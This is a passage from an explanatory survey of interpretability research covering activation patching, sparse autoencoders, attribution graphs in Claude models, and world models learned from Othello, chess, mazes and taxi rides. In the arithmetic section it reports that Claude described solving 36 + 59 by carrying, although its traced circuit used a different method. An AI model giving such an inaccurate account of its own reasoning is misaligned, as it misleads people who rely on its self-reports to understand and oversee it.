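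The direction halfway between the two is **v** = (0.71, 0.71). The activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have readings of 0.71 and −0.71 along **v**. The patch adds 1.41**v**, or (1, 1), to the Colosseum's activation, which becomes (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "Paris". The patch uses the first number to tell the sentences apart and the second to change the answer, although the model never connects the two.

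Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be a real case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The right answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction that changed the model's preference between the two names, and found one in an MLP layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. To detect such cases, they remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore and repeat the patch. In the example with two numbers, this leaves only the second number, which is the same for both sentences, so the patch no longer has an effect.

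*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this check also rejects correct directions. Its example is a tiny network that turns an input *x* into the hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals *x*. The third number carries the information, since copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction gives an output of only 1.8.

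That result depends on the new direction having a length of 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling it to 1 gives an output of 5 again, so it now passes the check. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales directions, but they expect this to widen the gap, whereas in their example it closes the gap. The example doesn't show that the check works, either. The network has only one output number, so after rescaling, every direction with any effect would pass, including ones that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory.

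Wu and colleagues' reply makes a stronger objection to the experiment itself. Patching in GPT-2's MLP layers switched the answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the unpatched model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the patch changed the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which can shift without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also say that a convincing example of the effect would be a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure, not an illusion.

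Either way, the example with two numbers shows that we may not be able to infer what happens in a normal run from a successful patch. This should be less of a problem for SAE directions than for directions researchers find by searching for an effect, because SAE training doesn't take effects into account. But the risk returns when researchers choose latents by whether the intervention works, as they do with the trained masks in the RAVEL editing test.

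### Editing one attribute at a time

The same three researchers, Makelov, Lange and Nanda, later used the task with names to test SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025). They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. They built a dictionary from labelled sentences. For example, its direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences.

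To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted one direction and added another, then checked whether the model gave the same answer as when they inserted the real activation from a sentence about Anna. This test is more demanding than steering because it requires a particular answer at normal strength. For SAEs, they allowed a comparable edit that removes one latent and adds one. They also measured how much of the activation the edit replaced, since an SAE with one latent for each whole sentence could pass by replacing the whole activation.

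Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the labelled dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and TopK, were competitive with it, especially when the researchers could choose the latents that worked best for each edit. These SAEs were trained on sentences of exactly this kind, which made the task easier. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse still.

An SAE with its directions frozen at their random starting values also did significantly worse. So the claim that random directions work just as well is too strong, even though partly random directions matched trained ones on RAVEL. The directions SAEs learn contain something useful for changing what the model does.

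These edits are probably the best evidence in this section that latents can match variables in a computation. But Makelov and colleagues knew which attributes to test because earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 solves the task. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, and others use that information to steer the model away from it, so it answers with the other name. The edits confirm that the attributes matter, but researchers learned how the model combines them by tracing the connections between the heads.

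## Tracing chains of features through a computation

A model that has stored "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin" as separate facts must combine them to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Steering a single latent can't show whether a model does this. Researchers look for chains of features that combine facts by tracing circuits, which are diagrams showing which units contribute to an output and how strongly each unit affects the others.

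### Circuits built from latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits of SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of every attention step and MLP. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so they wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term. Because this sum equals the activation exactly, they could treat the latents and error terms as if they were parts of the model.

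Marks and colleagues then estimated how much each part affects the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Suppose the model reads "The teacher" and we measure how much more probability it gives to "are" than to "is". We then change one latent to the value it has on "The teachers" and see how much the difference in probability changes. Doing this for every latent would take too long, so they approximated the effect by multiplying the change in the latent by the average slope of the difference at ten points between the latent's two values. They kept the parts with large effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

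A circuit's faithfulness score measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. The score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model with every part set to its average. Circuits of fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

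The earlier comparison of SAE latents with neurons put the neurons at a disadvantage. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work used the entries of the MLP's output. They instead used the neurons inside the MLP, where the non-linear step happens, and a better way of estimating effects. On the same kind of test, about 200 of these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness, about as good as SAE latents. Finding a compact circuit of SAE latents is therefore not evidence that they are the right units.

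The circuits that people can read also tend to be much less faithful than the highest-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues interpreted a circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". One path detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. Another carries that information to the end of the clause, using latents that detect where the clause begins and ends. This is a sensible account of what the grammar requires, but they limited the circuit to 86 parts to keep the diagram readable, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

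### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes activations but not how an MLP turns one set of latents into another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this step is hard to trace because a latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear step. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then trace the computation through the transcoder's latents instead of the MLP's neurons.

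Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLPs using few latents at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used up to 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
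2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. Choose one prompt. Fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at the values they had in the original model, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.
4. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later latent and to the output.
5. Remove the latents with little influence on the output, and group the rest by hand according to their roles.

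The finished diagram is an attribution graph. Step 3 makes the fourth step easy, because with attention and rescaling fixed, the contribution of latent *s* to latent *t* is just

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the value of *s* and *w* is a fixed weight for that prompt. For instance, if a "Dallas" latent has the value 3 and its weight to a "Texas" latent is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If a "state" latent contributes another 0.4 and an error term contributes −0.3, the total is 1.6, and the "Texas" latent is active if this exceeds its threshold.

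After step 3, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so this match isn't evidence that the graph is right. The graph is a hypothesis that researchers then have to test by changing latents in the original model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

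Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capitals. The Texas latents and the capital-promoting latents both activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, possibly a memorised association, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

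The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active and the model named the capital of another state. The latents that promote capitals hardly changed. When the researchers suppressed those latents instead, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

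This is stronger evidence than the effect of turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because the researchers changed an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and used the graph to predict one particular new word. A general push towards California could as easily have produced "Los Angeles". To produce "Sacramento", the rest of the circuit must still select a capital while using the new state.

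Word association could still explain the last step, since "Sacramento" may be the word most associated with both "California" and "capital". But even then, the model works out an internal state for Texas from "Dallas" and uses it. The swap doesn't show whether that state corresponds to a place or to the way people write about the place.

The two steps don't depend on the transcoder, either, since Arora and colleagues found them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups that matched those in Claude. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a group's strength altered the top answer for every group except the one for "state". Across 50 questions of this kind, they could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting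 a single neuron. Dictionaries trained on the same model can differ a lot, so this agreement between two models and two kinds of unit is stronger evidence than another example from the same transcoder would be.

### One swap, several questions

The Sacramento result has a gap because the California latents came from a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento" and might have carried some of that answer. One way to check is to make the same swap in questions with different answers.

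Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. The directions in this study don't come from an SAE or a transcoder. They come from a tool called the Jacobian lens, which starts from the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the last layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

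Here **h** is the residual stream, *t* is the position of the change, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average is over positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining *J* with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A small change in that direction does the most to make the model produce that token, now or later. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along each concept's direction and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

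Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and replaced the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might have worked because the direction for "spider" contained a trace of "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

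They then replaced the "France" feature with the "China" feature in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers to the ones for China. If it worked by leaking the answers, the "China" direction would need to contain Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and the question would need to select among them. A direction like that is close to what we would mean by a representation of China.

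The larger test had 192 trials and covered sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap made the predicted answer the model's top choice in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so the model may represent those concepts in some other way. The 40% rate is far higher than we'd expect if the directions only promoted their own words, because then swapping in "China" should produce "China", not "Beijing".

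The swap had no effect on some tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it changed its answer from the peseta to the franc. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

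The same thing happened with line lengths. When the researchers changed the count along these directions and asked how long a line was, the model's answer changed, from 46 to 65 in one case, but it still broke the line in the same place. The model evidently breaks lines using another count that this intervention doesn't change, perhaps something like the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. So a failed swap shows only that the task tested doesn't use the form of the information that was changed.

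These results are among the best evidence that a model has reusable internal states for things in the world, but they are weaker evidence that SAE latents represent those states. The directions the lens finds account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, and only a small fraction of SAE latents point in similar directions. The other latents are mostly about syntax and other low-level details.

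### The same question in three languages

The Dallas circuit answers questions in English, so its latents could depend on English words. Lindsey and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

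The computation has three parts, which the researchers could change separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. When they replaced the latents for "antonym" with latents for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the latents for size on the word "small" with latents for temperature, again from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the latents that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

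We wouldn't expect a model that had learned only which words go together within each language to respond correctly to parts taken from another. The model could have learned the links between languages from translated text, but it would still have built a shared representation from them. However, the synonym swap needed unnaturally high values. It started to work when the latents were set to about four times their strength in the synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. We can't tell from this how the circuit responds to "synonym" latents at normal strength.

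The shared latents for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, so English seems to be the default output language. Larger models appear to share more of their latents across languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model.

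### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

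Suppressing latents for "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line that ended in "habit". Activating latents for "green" produced a line that ended in "green", with different words leading up to it. The same changes at other positions had no effect. When the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One published example for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the latents represent the animal as well as the word. The researchers found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

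Other models do much less of this. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and the probes did well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of completions then followed the new rhyme, although the test used only five pairs of prompts. In all the other models, the replacement had almost no effect, because they still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead of using the information at the line break.

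In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring a plan to cause both the planned word and a suitable lead-up to it. They traced transcoder circuits in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the largest one completed "Someone who handles financial records is", latents for "accountant" helped it choose "an" over "a". Removing those latents made "an" less likely. In prompts where smaller models wrongly chose "a", multiplying the relevant latents by five made the right article much more likely. But in rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

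A planned rhyme concerns the text the model is about to write, so it is little evidence about whether the model represents the outside world. But it is some evidence that a model which predicts one token at a time can do more than respond to the words it has already seen.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic has exact relations that we can compare with a model's circuit. Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths instead. One combines "about 36" and "about 60" and activates a latent for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits and activates a latent for sums that end in 5. Together, these paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

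The path for last digits goes through latents that work like entries in a table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". There is a mathematical reason why the model needs them. Before its non-linear step, a latent adds up a contribution *u* from the first number and a contribution *v* from the second. For any such latent,

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

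Suppose each of the two numbers in a sum contributes separately to a latent's input, and the latent is active when the total is above a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these pairs combine the same four contributions and at least one total must be above the threshold. Neither pair sums to 5, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model has to detect particular combinations first.

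The interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit and left the rough estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given a number ending in 2, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

The latent for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of references. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A latent that only tracked which symbols appear together in sums would be unlikely to have this effect in a bibliography.

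The model therefore has internal states that match relations between numbers and uses them to get the answer, but it has nothing like the textbook procedure. A researcher who looked only for a carried digit might have concluded that the model can't add. Asking the model wouldn't have revealed its method either, because when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

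These latents were also easy to misread, even in arithmetic. The researchers looked at the passages that activated the latent for "6 plus 9" and at first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by testing it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can test the "Texas" latent that completely.

### How much the graphs leave out

The researchers selected all these cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. Even in those cases, the diagrams show only a small part of the computation. The experiments are good evidence that a model can work in these ways, but they don't measure how often it does.

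The method is a little more accurate than a common summary suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when the transcoder completely replaces the model's activations, the top prediction matches the original on only about 50% of prompts. That figure comes from an 18-layer research model, and Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy predictions by testing only tokens that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. The match can be much closer on narrower tasks, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model on the prompts it studied.

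For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%. This error appears in the graphs as error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% began at error terms. When Claude refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, the researchers couldn't trace why, because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term.

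A replacement model can also give the right output through a different computation from the original model's. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. They found a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Short links are therefore more trustworthy than the long chains that make the method interesting.

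Some of the agreement between the intervention experiments and the graph is also automatic. The technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on latents before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. For these reasons, they put most weight on changes in the model's final output, such as a change to "Sacramento".

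The most serious omission is that the graphs don't explain the attention patterns, which they take from the original model, although attention often determines which information the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a latent that was active on the correct option, but not how the model had identified that option as correct. Attention also carries the step from "antonym" to "large" in the multilingual circuit, so that circuit's graph doesn't explain how the model gets from the operation to its result.

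## Models trained on games, mazes and street maps

A short program can compute the exact position in a board game from the moves played so far, so researchers can check how much of that position a network represents, which they can't do with ordinary text. Several groups have trained small networks on lists of moves, treating each game as a sentence, and compared the networks' activations with the true state of the game, maze or city.

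### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still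 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers looked for the board by training probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of the squares, only a little better than the 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a non-linear step were wrong on only 1.7% of the squares at the best layer, compared with 25% for random weights.

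They then changed the activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, and checked whether the network's predictions fitted the new board. If the new board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted as errors the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

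The unreachable boards matter most because no training game contains one, so the network can't have learned what follows them by counting which moves follow which. Its later layers seem to apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board the earlier layers represent.

### Mine or yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that OthelloGPT's representation of the board had seemed non-linear because of the choice of labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so every disc changes category from one turn to the next. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. A non-linear representation would have been a problem for SAEs, since a latent reads an activation with a weighted sum.

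The first linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. If "mine" and black to move are each written as 1, and "yours" and white to move as −1, a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the cases where their product is 1 from those where it is −1. A linear probe for "black" therefore failed even though the activations encoded both facts linearly.

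Editing the board also became simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction changed a disc's owner and left 0.10 errors on average, while adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their board features were very similar.

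OthelloGPT doesn't always depend on the whole board, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a simpler rule might be enough by then. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

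### Hundreds of local rules

OthelloGPT has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in eight layers. It can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because that would take one layer per move, and a game has up to 60 moves.

It seems to do so with many narrow rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that earlier researchers found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it. The same pattern one row down needs a different neuron.

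Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these rules describe a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square with an opponent's disc diagonally next to it and one of the player's own discs beyond that.

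To test the rules, they removed the neurons that matched one such pattern. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe. But the network must also have other ways of finding the move, because it kept more than a tenth of its probability in the other 66% of positions where the removed pattern made it legal.

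I think it's a mistake to treat these rules as an alternative to a world model, because the rules in layer 5 take the state of the board as their input, and the editing experiments show that the network uses that state. The local rules are better evidence of how general the network's knowledge is. A person who understands diagonal captures can apply the idea anywhere on the board, whereas OthelloGPT seems to have learned it separately for each place. The network may encode that two squares are neighbours only through which squares a neuron checks, and a dictionary would miss that.

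### What sparse autoencoders recover from board games

Researchers had already used probes to find the board in linear form inside these networks, so the networks are a fair test for SAEs. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs on OthelloGPT and over 500 on a similar network that had learned from 16 million human chess games. They checked the latents against a list of properties, one for each kind of piece on each square, for a total of 768 in chess and 128 in Othello.

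Their first measure, *coverage*, tests whether single latents match single properties. For each property, they found the latent that detects it best and calculated its F1 score. If *P* is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and *R* is the share of the property's occurrences that it catches, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Coverage is the average of these scores over all the properties.

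The second measure, *board reconstruction*, lets several latents share the work. In 1,000 games, the researchers noted which properties were present at least 95% of the time when a latent was active. In 1,000 new games, they predicted a property whenever any of its latents was active, and compared the resulting board with the real one, again using F1. These are the best results for each method:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
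|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the trained and random networks is much larger on this test than it was on auto-interpretability scores for language models. A latent that only detects a token does badly here, because a knight that moved to f3 may since have moved again or been captured.

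Latents can score low on coverage and still reconstruct the board well together. A latent that is active only on boards with a given property, but on just a third of them, has an F1 score of 0.5, about the average here. Several such latents, each active on different boards, could together reconstruct the position. Karvonen and colleagues mention latents for common arrangements of pieces, which would behave like this. For instance, a latent for the usual position after castling would show where the king, a rook and three pawns are, but would be inactive if one of the pawns had moved. The sparsity penalty favours latents that combine several pieces in this way.

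Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer. The SAEs used activations from after the sixth of eight layers, where the network has already begun to compute legal moves from the board. A shortage of latents can't explain the gap, because the larger dictionaries had 8,192, more than ten for every chess property. Single squares don't seem to be the wrong units for Othello either, because editing the board one square at a time changes the network's moves correctly.

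Judging these networks by individual SAE latents would underestimate what they represent. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an SAE found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello network. A different SAE design applied to an earlier layer found 33, but probes could read all 180.

Some of the chess latents respond to a relation among pieces anywhere on the board, unlike the neuron for A4. One is active when a rook threatens a queen. Another detects moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. However, many other latents responded only to particular tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't change any latents to see whether the network uses them.

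They also found that dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures, although the larger ones recovered the board better. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which studies a chess network called Maia-2 that imitates players of different strengths, takes this into account by selecting SAEs partly by how well single latents detect 93 labelled chess concepts. This is a sensible way to get useful latents for steering, but it also means that the match between those latents and chess concepts is partly a result of the selection.

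### Broken rules

A model of a game should include which moves are legal as well as the current state of the board. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues divided illegal Othello moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap no opposing pieces, and those that would be legal only if it were the opponent's turn. OthelloGPT gave illegal moves little probability throughout the game, though this rose to about 7% at move 58. Linear probes on its activations could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish the three kinds of illegal move.

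The first of these results is unsurprising. The network's whole task is to output legal moves, so information about which moves are legal has to appear somewhere before the output. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, this information is not emergent.

A second detector needs no labelled examples of violations. It measures how far the activation **z** travels from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \|\mathbf{z}_t - \mathbf{z}_{t-1}\|$$

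The researchers compared each distance with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. They then scored each move by comparing the average for four moves, starting with the move being tested, with the average for the previous four. After a violation, the activations tended to change less than usual. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using distances between SAE latents instead raised this to about 75% for the best of eight SAE designs.

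The activations change when a move breaks the rules, and some dictionaries make the change a little clearer, but this is weak evidence that the network represents the rules. The detector needs the next three moves to classify the current one, its scores for legal and illegal moves overlap a lot, and the researchers left causal tests to future work.

### Switching passages in a maze on and off

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, did change the latents. They trained networks on mazes of up to 7 × 7 cells. The text describing each maze lists every pair of cells with an open passage between them, in random order and with a semicolon after each pair. It then gives a start and a target, and the network has to write the path between them cell by cell. The mazes contain no loops, so each has only one correct path. The two networks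 they studied, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of the mazes. These networks differ mainly in how they represent a token's position in the text.

In the first layer of both networks, attention heads copy information about the two cells that a passage connects to the semicolon that follows them. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations after this layer and used decision trees to find the latents that show whether a particular passage exists. Terry's SAE had one latent for each passage, while Stan's represented each passage with two, one specific to that passage and one shared by all passages.

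The researchers added a passage by setting its latent, at every semicolon, to the highest value they had observed for it, and removed a passage by setting its latent to zero. In one example, switching on the latent for the passage between cells (1,2) and (1,3) made Terry take a path through that passage, where the text had a wall. They tried 200 mazes for each passage and counted a success when the network solved the altered maze correctly.

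Adding passages worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible reason is that switching off a passage's latent leaves the passage listed in the text, so later layers could read it again from the original tokens.

In Stan, adding a passage worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. Removal was not a fair test, because it required a text with more passages than Stan had seen in training, and Stan fails on such texts even without any intervention. Yet Stan could sometimes use an extra passage that researchers had switched on directly, so its ability to find a path extends a little beyond the mazes it can process as text.

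This is better evidence that the model uses the representation than turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because the correct new path depends on the rest of the maze, so making the words for two cells more likely wouldn't produce it. Editing with the SAE also worked, while earlier attempts to edit networks like Stan with probes had not. The researchers attribute those failures to a single probe direction mixing the specific signal with the shared one.

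But the mazes are much weaker evidence than Othello that a network can infer a world its text doesn't directly describe. Every passage in a maze is written out in the text, so a latent for the passage between (1,2) and (1,3) is close to a detector for those two tokens side by side. An Othello transcript lists only the moves, not the discs on the board after each one.

### A street map that looked incoherent

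Networks trained on taxi rides seemed at first to show that a network can predict text almost perfectly without learning the world the text describes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as N, NW and E. The best network was trained on random walks and chose legal turns 99% of the time.

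The researchers had this network generate rides, then drew a map of the streets that those rides would require. The map included many streets that don't exist. The network also did much worse when they repeatedly forced it to turn away from its destination. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Researchers applied similar tests to two versions of OthelloGPT. The version trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games began to produce invalid games when they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

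Beckmann and colleagues returned to the taxi case in September 2026 and studied the activations inside the network trained on random walks. The network has 48 layers, and each activation is a list of 1,600 numbers. They averaged the activations from rides passing through each of about 4,500 intersections and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They could then tell where the taxi was by comparing a new activation with the averages at layer 18. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

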